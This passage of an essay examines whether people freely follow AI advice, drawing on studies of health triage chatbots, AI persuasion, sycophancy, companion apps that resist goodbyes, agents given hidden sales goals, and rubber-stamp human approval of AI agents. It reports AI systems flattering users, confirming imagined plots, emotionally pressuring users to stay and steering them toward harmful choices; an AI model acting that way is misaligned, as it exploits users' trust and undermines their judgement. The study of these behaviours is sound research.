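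Lack of insurance seems to matter most in the use of AI for mental health. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports from KFF's data that 40 per cent of uninsured adults had used AI for health, against 31 per cent of insured adults. KFF found no such difference for physical health, but 30 per cent of the uninsured had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14 per cent of the insured.

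Some people use AI in place of a professional they could have seen. Raynes and Maese report that 14 per cent of recent users had skipped a visit in the past 30 days because of what the AI told them. According to West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, the question was about a provider they "otherwise would have seen". A complete lack of access therefore cannot explain these decisions, though a high price might have made people more willing to accept a reason not to go. Strong trust doesn't explain most of them either, because only 4 per cent of recent users strongly trusted the information.

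Even an available doctor can seem a poor alternative. In the same survey, 21 per cent of recent users said they had turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. PBS reports that about as many were too embarrassed to talk to a person. People can usually bear embarrassment, but a woman who wants advice about a violent partner may have good reason not to ask anyone who knows him.

The figures for other kinds of advice are rougher. Nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice, according to a 2025 Ipsos survey cited in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). About half of Americans ask AI for financial advice, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice*. It reports that following the advice would bring people closer to the saving and spending that standard economic models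 recommend. But the AI was poor at adjusting spending after a sudden change in income, which is when many people fall into debt.

### A trial of personal advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people act on a chatbot's advice about their lives. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They recruited 2,302 people from a sample designed to represent the UK population, and each person chose to answer questions about health, work or relationships. Most then discussed that topic with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the advice.

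Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 per cent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had received tips about their hobbies. The control group's high rate suggests that people count quite small things as following advice. The difference between the groups puts the effect of discussing a personal problem at about 16 percentage points, much less than the headline figure of three-quarters.

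People followed consequential advice about as often as trivial advice. Luettgau and colleagues used an AI system to grade each conversation on how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. More than 60 per cent of people followed even the advice in the top two grades. The seriousness of the person's problem mattered somewhat more. People were most likely to follow advice when their problem was moderately serious, and 62 per cent followed it when they rated their problem as very serious.

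Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people did not adjust their reliance to the stakes. Following sound advice about a serious problem is not a mistake, but the finding would be worrying if people would have followed bad advice just as readily. The trial cannot show whether they would, because a filter checked every reply and replaced the harmful ones. Other research suggests that people do consider the reasons they are given. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

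The advice did little for participants' well-being. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt worse than those who had talked about hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported larger improvements, but this was equally true of those given hobby tips, so willingness to try something may explain the improvements better than the quality of the advice.

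These findings rely on what participants said they did. Maier and colleagues observed an actual decision: 423 people chose how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. On average, people gave £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT-5.5, £28.30 after talking to another person, and £30.40 after talking to nobody. The differences could be due to chance, even though people rated the AI as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers.

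Rating an adviser highly is therefore different from following its advice. But the experiment is a weak test of whether people follow advice, because the AI and human advisers who named an amount suggested nearly the same one, about £36. People also know how generous they want to be. They are much less likely to know whether a lump is dangerous or a debt is still enforceable, so an adviser has more room to change what they do in those cases.

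### Medical decisions with and without a language model

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested that kind of question in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), using data they collected between August and October 2024. Each of 1,298 people in the UK imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. They chose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that led them to that choice. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

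Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

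Much of the models' knowledge did not reach the people using them. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but they usually mentioned wrong ones as well, and people could not reliably tell which were right. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

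These are old models, and the participants had no real symptoms to frighten them or to describe from experience. But stronger models may not close the gap by themselves. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI systems playing patients, the AI systems scored better than the human participants had, so high scores in tests without people are an unreliable guide to how well people will do.

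*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a later trial with real users, offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. It compared a plain chatbot with two versions of an agent that takes people step by step through preparing for an appointment. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians found their conversations more comprehensive. The trial supports the idea that better design can draw out information people would otherwise omit. But everyone in it used AI, and it measured how prepared they felt, so it doesn't overturn Bean and colleagues' finding about whether people choose the right care.

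### Chest pain, no insurance and a chatbot

Daniel, a hypothetical 46-year-old American without health insurance, has felt tightness in his chest on and off since the morning. His wife thinks it is stress. The hospital's emergency department must examine him even if he can't pay, but it may bill him thousands of dollars. The nearest cheap clinic's first opening is in nine days. He describes the pain to a chatbot and asks whether he can wait.

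Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, give some idea of the answer he might get. They tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 52 per cent of its responses to emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone straight to hospital. But those emergencies involved only two conditions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further 128 responses about textbook emergencies, including a tear in the body's main artery, which often causes sudden chest pain, it made no such errors.

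Daniel would probably get good advice, then, if his pain fitted the classic picture. Pain that comes and goes is harder to judge. Where doctors considered either an emergency visit or one within 48 hours acceptable, ChatGPT Health recommended the later visit 73 per cent of the time. His wife's opinion could also affect the advice if he repeated it. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13 per cent of responses when a relative's reassurance was included, compared with 3 per cent when it was not, usually towards less urgent care. Mentioning a lack of insurance or transport had no significant effect, although the results were too imprecise to rule one out. The study required the system to pick one of four letters, which may have produced errors that a normal conversation would avoid.

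Suppose the chatbot tells Daniel that he has probably strained a muscle and can wait, and he stays at home. Whether he stays voluntarily, in Olsaretti's sense, depends on his reason. If he believes the answer and would have stayed even if the hospital were free, the bill is not his reason, though his decision may still rest on a poor understanding of his condition. If he would have gone to a free hospital, he is staying because of the bill, and the chatbot's answer has only made that easier to accept.

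The hospital's price may also be lower than Daniel thinks, because some hospitals reduce or cancel bills for poor patients. If his hospital does this, he has an acceptable alternative that he doesn't know about, like Hilda facing the empty gun. A chatbot that told him about this help would correct his false belief, which might help him more than a guess about his diagnosis.

### Does the AI add an option?

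The argument that it does is that Daniel can still go to hospital, wait for the clinic or guess, and can now also ask a chatbot. Nobody has threatened him or taken anything away, and removing the chatbot would not get him a doctor. It should be compared with a search engine, his realistic alternative, rather than with a good physician. Many people also use AI to get more from the care they have. In KFF's survey, 58 per cent of those who had asked AI about their physical health later saw a provider, and Raynes and Maese report that 46 per cent of users felt more confident talking to one.

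Sometimes the AI can supply most of what the person lacks. A tenant who must answer an eviction claim by Friday and cannot afford a lawyer needs a written defence. A chatbot can draft one tonight, and she can file it herself. If the draft is legally correct, she has an option she did not have before. Daniel's position is worse because a chatbot can advise him to get an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, but cannot perform the test.

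The case against rests on that difference. Daniel can easily follow advice to stay at home, but he may be unable to follow advice to go to hospital. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose 100 people like him have a real emergency, and 40 of them would go to hospital without AI. The chatbot recognises half of the emergencies and tells the other half to stay at home, and three-quarters of people follow its advice. It persuades 22 or 23 of the 60 who would have stayed at home to go, and 15 of the 40 who would have gone to stay, so on balance it helps by sending 7 or 8 more people to hospital.

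More generally, if people follow both kinds of advice at the same rate *f*, the share who go to hospital changes by

*f*(*s* − *g*),

where *s* is the share of emergencies the chatbot recognises and *g* is the share of people who would have gone without it. A mediocre chatbot can therefore help people who would otherwise rarely seek care while harming people who usually would.

Now suppose that, because of the bill, only 30 per cent follow advice to go, while 75 per cent still follow advice to stay. The chatbot persuades 9 people to go and 15 to stay, so it does more harm than good. Its answers are as accurate as before, but the price of care has changed which of them people can act on.

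Adding an option can also cause others to disappear. If a health service closes its nurse telephone line because patients can ask a chatbot, patients who preferred talking to a nurse lose that choice. Whether the AI adds freedom then depends on whether we compare the new arrangement with the old one or with having no advice at all.

Both sides are right about part of Daniel's situation. Asking the chatbot costs him nothing and leaves his other options open, so it hardly matters that he would rather have asked a doctor. He can weigh its answer and act on it freely if he would have done the same with a doctor within reach. But if he stays home because he can't afford the hospital, the chatbot's advice does not make that choice voluntary. Even then, banning the chatbot would leave him with less information and make hospital care no more affordable. His need is a reason to improve the advice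 and make care easier to reach, and also a reason not to treat his use of the chatbot as an agreement to bear the harm if its answer is wrong.

### What accepting the terms of service shows

Daniel clicked to accept the chatbot's terms of service before he asked his first question, perhaps a year ago. That click is some evidence that he knew he was using a commercial AI product, but very weak evidence that he consented to act on today's answer about his chest.

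He could not have considered that answer then, because it did not exist. He did not know that he would have chest pain, and the company may have replaced the underlying model several times since. He authorized the company to provide a service, which is a separate act from deciding to stay at home. People also tend to accept familiar-looking consent dialogs without weighing them, so he may not have understood even the first agreement.

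People sometimes hand over a whole class of decisions, as a patient may tell her physician to decide everything about her treatment. But a company can't easily argue that users agreed to follow its product's diagnoses when its terms say the product is not for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people use such products to decide how urgently they need care, despite the disclaimer.

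A warning beside the answer would be better timed, but whether a user sees one depends heavily on the product. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examined 855 responses to mental health questions from each of several models. Grok 4.3 recommended consulting a professional in 97.7 per cent of its responses and Claude Opus 4.5 in 63.5 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was not a doctor in 47 per cent of its responses, the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash in 0.4 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

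More warnings might not change much. Luettgau and colleagues told everyone in their trial to treat the AI's advice with caution, and three-quarters still said they followed the advice. This does not prove that they ignored the warning, because they may have been cautious and found the advice sensible. For Daniel, being told to see a professional is of little use unless he also learns where to find one he can afford.

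People can also agree to terms while having serious doubts. In KFF's survey, 41 per cent of people who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results, and 65 per cent of those who had uploaded it were worried about its privacy. Their acceptance of the terms doesn't show whether each person decided that an explanation of their results was worth the risk or had nobody else to explain them.

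### Patients whose clinician uses the AI

A patient may also depend on AI advice that her clinician asked for and she did not. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that ran from April to July 2025 with 103 clinical officers, health workers who diagnose and treat patients without being physicians. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with a language model and 51 to work without it, and patients received whichever kind of care their officer was assigned to give. Of 9,702 patient encounters, 11 ended in withdrawal from the study, 4 in the AI group and 7 in the other.

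The tiny number of withdrawals does not show that patients consented to the AI. Patients withdrew at least as often when their officer did not use it, so the withdrawals are unlikely to reflect objections to AI. Staying in the study also does not show that a patient understood what the AI did or believed she could refuse it and still see someone. Like a 97 per cent approval rate, a withdrawal rate near zero is ambiguous, because the patients may have been satisfied or may have seen no other way to get treated.

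How much clinicians should tell patients about the tools they use is debatable. One view is that the patient consents to the treatment, whatever tools helped to choose it, and the clinician remains responsible for the recommendation. Doctors do not normally tell patients which textbook they consulted, and patients would learn little from having to approve every piece of software.

This works well if the clinician actually judges the case, but less well if the AI's answer can displace that judgement, as it did for many of the physicians who classified heart sounds. A patient who hears that "the doctor makes the final decision" may think the doctor and the AI reached the same conclusion independently, when the doctor mostly followed the AI. She needs to know what the AI contributed, whether the clinician reached a view without it, and what would happen if she did not want it used. A waiting-room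 notice that the clinic uses AI does not give her this information.

The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict tool shows why an insurer's statements about who decides claims matter. If the company broke its promise that clinicians would decide them, as the plaintiffs allege, members could not have objected to the tool's role because they did not know about it. Even if she had known, someone recovering from a stroke could not easily have changed insurers.

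Refusal is easiest to arrange when the AI only assists with a task the clinician can do alone. In the primary-care trial, the language model cost about four US cents per patient, so switching it off for one consultation would barely change a clinic's software costs, though the officer's time may cost more. If the patient must wait three months for someone willing to work without AI, she may be unable to use her right to decline. She might also get worse care, because a clinician who has come to rely on the tool may do less well without it. That is a reason to warn her, and she may then sensibly decide to accept the AI.

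Sometimes the only clinic a patient can reach will treat her only with the help of AI. If she objects, whether the clinic is coercing her depends on whether it already owes her care. A private clinic that opens in a town with no other doctor doesn't coerce residents by offering only AI-assisted care, because it gives them an option they didn't have before, even if they would like a better one. But a public clinic that must treat everyone in its district coerces a patient if it threatens to turn her away for declining an optional AI tool, because she is already entitled to care.

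## Persuasion, flattery and emotional pressure from the AI

Daniel was under pressure from a hospital bill that the chatbot didn't set. But an AI adviser can also pressure people through what it writes. Suppose Marta asks her AI debt adviser whether to combine three debts into one new loan. The adviser might send her thirty facts in favour of the loan, more than she could check in an evening. It might praise her for taking charge of her finances so that she trusts whatever it suggests next. If she says she wants to sleep on it, the adviser might reply that it hates being left alone. The company that runs the adviser might also earn a commission on every loan without telling her.

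The thirty facts are reasons, even if she can't weigh them all. Praise and loneliness are not reasons to take out a loan, so if they sway her, they bypass her judgement. The commission is harder to classify, because each argument the adviser makes may be sound, but she would weigh them differently if she knew why it had selected them.

### Out-arguing the debaters

Early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and those that faced professional debaters could not match them, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, against people with proven skill at persuasion.

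In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants whether they were writing to a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, compared with the control group |
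|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to a debater's length and speed | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

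The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Without limits, it produced 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the volume of information probably explains much of the AI's advantage. Volume can't be the only factor in persuasion, because the coached debaters made fewer than five claims per conversation and were still as persuasive as the slowed-down AI.

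The experiments don't show why a flood of claims persuades people, so it is unclear whether the claims give them reasons. Each claim might add a little support, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters most to a particular listener. In both cases the listener is responding to reasons. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, and then a long list of weak arguments could work as well as a list of good ones.

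In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each participant could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

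These effects faded. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation detectably changed how much they gave. In the policy experiments, the AI's effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to one indistinguishable from zero. A persuasive adviser may therefore matter most when someone acts at once, as Marta would if she signed the loan that evening. The human persuaders had to write to strangers, and might do better face to face or with people who know them.

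### Agreement that wins trust

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with users too readily or to flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models descriptions of things people had done or were thinking of doing. The models affirmed these actions 49 per cent more often than human advisers did.

One of their tests used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum, chosen because members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases, about the same as a model choosing sides at random. General requests for advice gave better evidence that the models lean towards the user, since the models affirmed people 48 per cent more often than humans did. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so the rates may not describe current products.

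Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on the effects of flattery, with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own life over eight exchanges with an AI that the researchers had set either to affirm them or not to. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people read a single reply about an imagined conflict. Telling them that a human had written the reply made no reliable difference, but those who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected.

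People trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier preprint by Cheng and colleagues, reports that participants rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, and that its replies less often mentioned the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. The flattering AI therefore left out considerations that might have changed the user's mind.

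If Marta refuses her brother a loan and a sensible friend agrees with her decision, that is some evidence that she was right, but only if the friend would have told her when she was wrong. An adviser that agrees with everyone reassures her without giving her any information about whether she was right. If she takes its agreement as independent support, the adviser has exploited her reasoning.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

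Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Many earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, so their owners gain when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the chatbot and then say it was leaving, 200 times on each app.

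The wellness app Flourish never tried to stop users from leaving. On the other five apps, 37.4 per cent of the 1,000 replies used emotional pressure, ranging from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, or described it physically holding the user back.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye to it. When the chatbot just wished them well, they stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When it wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it existed only for them and needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.93 messages.

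In their statistical analysis, the researchers linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. They also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot as they left.

Guilt may have had little effect because the participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes. Someone who has confided in a companion chatbot every night for a year might find its pleas harder to ignore. But participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, so those who stayed longer had not necessarily wanted to leave. Participants could also end the conversation at any time.

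A promise of "one more thing" gives someone a reason to stay if there is something worth hearing. If the app makes the same promise to anyone who tries to leave, it is using their curiosity against their decision. A plea from a lonely friend can be a good reason to stay because the friend's feelings matter. A chatbot's plea appeals to the same concern, but unless the program suffers when a user closes it, a person who stays for its sake is acting on a false belief.

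### Advisers with hidden goals

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when whoever sets up an AI adviser gives it a goal that conflicts with the user's. Their 233 participants considered invented purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or invented emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had four options, one good and three harmful. A harmful tracker, for example, cost little at first but required a subscription that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget.

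Participants rated the options, talked to an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the agent tried to help. A second had secret instructions to steer the person towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same instructions and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Agent | Purchases: shifted to a harmful option | Purchases: found the agent helpful | Emotional problems: shifted to a harmful option | Emotional problems: found the agent helpful |
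|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 12.8% | 87.1% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 86.8% | 42.3% | 86.4% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 41.5% | 75.6% |

For purchases, the paper's abstract gives slightly different figures from its results section (35.8 per cent for the neutral agent and 62.3 per cent for the one with only a hidden goal), but the gap is large in both. The list of tactics did not make harmful choices more common, which suggests that a company could produce this effect without psychological expertise, just by telling the adviser what to sell.

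The agent with the list seldom used fabricated information, which appeared in 3.9 per cent of its replies about purchases and 1.9 per cent of those about emotional problems. Its most common tactic was to make the user feel good, which it did in 30 per cent of replies about purchases and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems. A rule against false statements would therefore not have covered most of its tactics.

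Participants had no money at stake and chose among invented, unbranded products that they could not look up elsewhere, so real buyers might be more careful. More than a quarter of the purchase decisions made with the neutral agent also shifted to a harmful option, so hidden goals do not explain all of the harmful shifts. All the agents also had the participants' personality test scores, which a company would have to infer from what its users wrote.

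### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade, flatter or manipulate. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar problems in ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. About 60 per cent of these used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more recent model than GPT-4o, which Sabour and colleagues tested. Two of the study's four researchers worked at Anthropic.

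Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, lead the user to leave moral judgements to the AI, or let the AI take over decisions that should express the user's own values. An AI classifier rated the severity of each of these risks, and its ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95 per cent of the time.

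Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

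Some users described elaborate plots against them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Others asked it to judge whether their partner was abusive, or to write messages to a lover or relative, which they then sent unchanged. Excessive agreement of this kind distorted users' beliefs much more often than outright invention did. But users usually asked for these judgments and messages, and many kept returning for more. Claude seldom pushed a reluctant person towards a goal of its own.

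Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users appeared to have adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, and to have done things they regretted or that went against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some people who had sent a message Claude wrote came back to say "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. Other companies' assistants may do better or worse than Claude.

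### How ratings can reward pleasing answers

When companies train assistants on human feedback, people rate or compare answers. A second AI system, called a preference model, learns to predict which answers people will like, and the company adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly with that model. Careless approvals could teach an agent to write plans that read smoothly, but ratings can teach an adviser to flatter even if users read every word, because users usually rate an answer before they have seen the results of following it.

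Suppose users compare a sound but unwelcome answer with a pleasing but unsound one. A share *k* of them notice the flaw and choose the sound answer. Of the rest, 75 per cent choose the pleasing one. The pleasing answer then wins most comparisons when

0.75(1 − *k*) > 0.5,

which means when *k* is less than one-third. Training on these comparisons would favour the unsound answer although nobody wanted bad advice.

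Real ratings show the same tendency. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Their share of rated conversations also grew over the period, though the researchers can't tell whether the model, its users or the kind of user who leaves ratings had changed.

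A preference model does not necessarily copy this tendency in full. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, and the researchers selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. If the model tended to score disempowering answers higher, choosing from more candidates should have raised their share among the selected answers, but the share hardly changed. Selecting answers this way would neither have made the problem much worse nor have fixed it.

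Companies now also train assistants on written principles and examples generated from them, so user ratings are only one influence on their behavior. The prompts in this test were also artificial and chosen to be difficult.

### Is a satisfied user a consenting one?

A company accused of manipulating people through its AI adviser might reply that users rate the adviser highly and keep coming back, and that they would leave if they objected to its influence. On this view, users' satisfaction shows that they consented.

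Sabour and colleagues' experiment can directly test whether a user's satisfaction is evidence that she wasn't manipulated, because the researchers knew which agents were manipulative. Suppose a person is equally likely to have talked to the neutral agent or to the manipulative agent that had only a hidden goal. If she calls the agent helpful after advice on a purchase, the chance that it was manipulating her falls from 50 to about 47 per cent. For emotional problems, it stays at almost exactly 50. Her satisfaction is therefore very weak evidence that she wasn't manipulated. If she doesn't call the agent helpful, the chance of manipulation rises to about 84 per cent for purchases but again barely changes for emotional problems.

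A user's decision to return to an AI adviser, or to stay with it, is also weak evidence that their consent is free. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the AI that made them less willing to apologise, and De Freitas and colleagues' participants stayed longer without enjoying it.

Users' satisfaction is more informative once they know what happened. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users rated conversations below average when there were signs, often including regret, that they had acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. Someone can report a message that ruined a friendship, but someone who still believes in an imaginary plot doesn't know that anything went wrong.

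Another problem with the argument is that being pleased with a result is different from agreeing to how it came about. A patient may be delighted with an operation her surgeon performed without asking her, but she did not consent to it. Conversely, Marta might choose a loan freely after honest advice and regret it when interest rates fall.

Still, people sometimes want what the critics call manipulation. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Someone who asks a chatbot for encouragement before a job interview knows that it will not be an impartial assessment, and may be right to be satisfied with it. Her satisfaction supports consent she had already given, because she understood what she was asking for, unlike the participants who talked to Sabour and colleagues' manipulative agents.

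### Persuasion by true reasons

Persuasive AI does not necessarily make people less free. If an adviser persuades Marta with true and relevant facts, her judgement is still her own, and she can't complain that the adviser explained them too well. On this view, hearing a weaker case from the canvassers did not make their donors any freer than the AI's donors.

Some of Hackenburg and colleagues' results support this reply. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants' ratings fell most for the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned, and only about half as much for enjoyment and feeling understood. This suggests the AI's advantage came more from information than from charm. Its effect on opinions also lasted at least as well as the human persuaders' did, whereas psychologists expect opinions formed without much thought to fade faster.

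But the reply applies only to true reasons, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, and participants could not be relied on to notice the difference.

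This matters for Fischer and Ravizza's test of whether a decision responds to reasons. A listener who would have been just as convinced by false claims is responding to what look like reasons, and whether they are good ones depends on the speaker. People rely on doctors and accountants in the same way, but they can usually find out who the expert works for and hold the expert responsible for lying. A user who relies on an AI adviser needs someone else to make sure its claims are true, because she will rarely catch errors herself.

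Facts can also mislead when someone selects them for effect. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI which side to argue. In a debate or a courtroom, an opponent would have argued the other side, but nobody does that when Marta talks to her debt adviser. If it gives her 37 claims in 14 minutes, she has about 23 seconds to read, judge and answer each one. Even if every claim is true, she might never learn that her existing lender would freeze the interest if she asked.

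If the adviser raises that option, gives her time to check the figures and tells her about the commission, its skill at persuasion does not make her choice less free. If it hides the commission to keep her from looking elsewhere, she does not understand whose advice she is taking, even if all its figures are correct.

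## Measuring whether people could and would have refused

An auditor who wants to know whether the council's clerks provide a real check on its payments can start with the records the software already keeps. These show how the clerks handled the proposals they received, but may not show how they would have handled a bad one, so the auditor may also need to run a test.

### What ordinary records show

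The simplest measure is the approval rate, the share of proposals that overseers approve. Software can also record how long each decision takes, how often overseers edit a proposal before approving it, and how often they override one. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that gain autonomy on repeat tasks only when a person authorizes it, would add how often each reviewer opens the panel of evidence. A reviewer who never opened the panel cannot have based an approval on the evidence in it, though opening the panel does not prove that the reviewer read it.

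Decision times can show that a review was too fast to be real, but a long time does not prove that anyone was reading. In the pull requests that Yu and colleagues studied, the median time from opening to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. Most likely, the requests waited longer in a queue rather than receiving more careful review.

Edits are better evidence of attention, because a clerk who corrects an amount has evidently looked at it. But if the council rewards edits, clerks can earn the reward with trivial changes, such as moving commas. A log should separate single approvals from standing permissions, because one click that grants a standing permission may otherwise appear as hundreds of approvals.

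The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such records to classify the AI agents that banks deploy. In one category, a person approves every material action. In the next, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. If the logs show that people approve by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would put the agent in the more autonomous category, whatever the bank's rules require. They concede that nobody has yet validated the thresholds for this, and they list as an open question which log patterns show careful review.

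Surveys can show what overseers believe they would lose by refusing, which logs do not record, but they are a poor guide to behaviour. Wu and colleagues found that 62 per cent of the developers they surveyed were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but developers who were more concerned about risks were not consistently more careful about approvals.

### Three clerks with the same approval rate

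Suppose three clerks each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 970 are sound and 30 are bad.

| Clerk | Bad proposals refused | Sound proposals refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every file and judges perfectly | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 at random | about 1 | about 29 | 97% |
| Refuses only unusually long files, all of them sound | 0 | 30 | 97% |

The approval rate is not enough to tell the perfect clerk from the useless ones. A lower rate would not show that a clerk judges well either. If only one of 1,000 proposals were bad, a clerk who refused 30 would have been wrong about at least 29 of them.

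To tell the clerks apart, an auditor needs both *H*, the share of bad requests that the overseer refuses, and *F*, the share of good ones that the overseer refuses. A browser game in which players approved or blocked an AI agent's commands shows why *H* is not enough by itself. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, 35.2 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 20.8 per cent did so while blocking no more than one safe command in five. Some of the others who caught every threat had blocked every command.

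### Telling good from bad, and being willing to refuse

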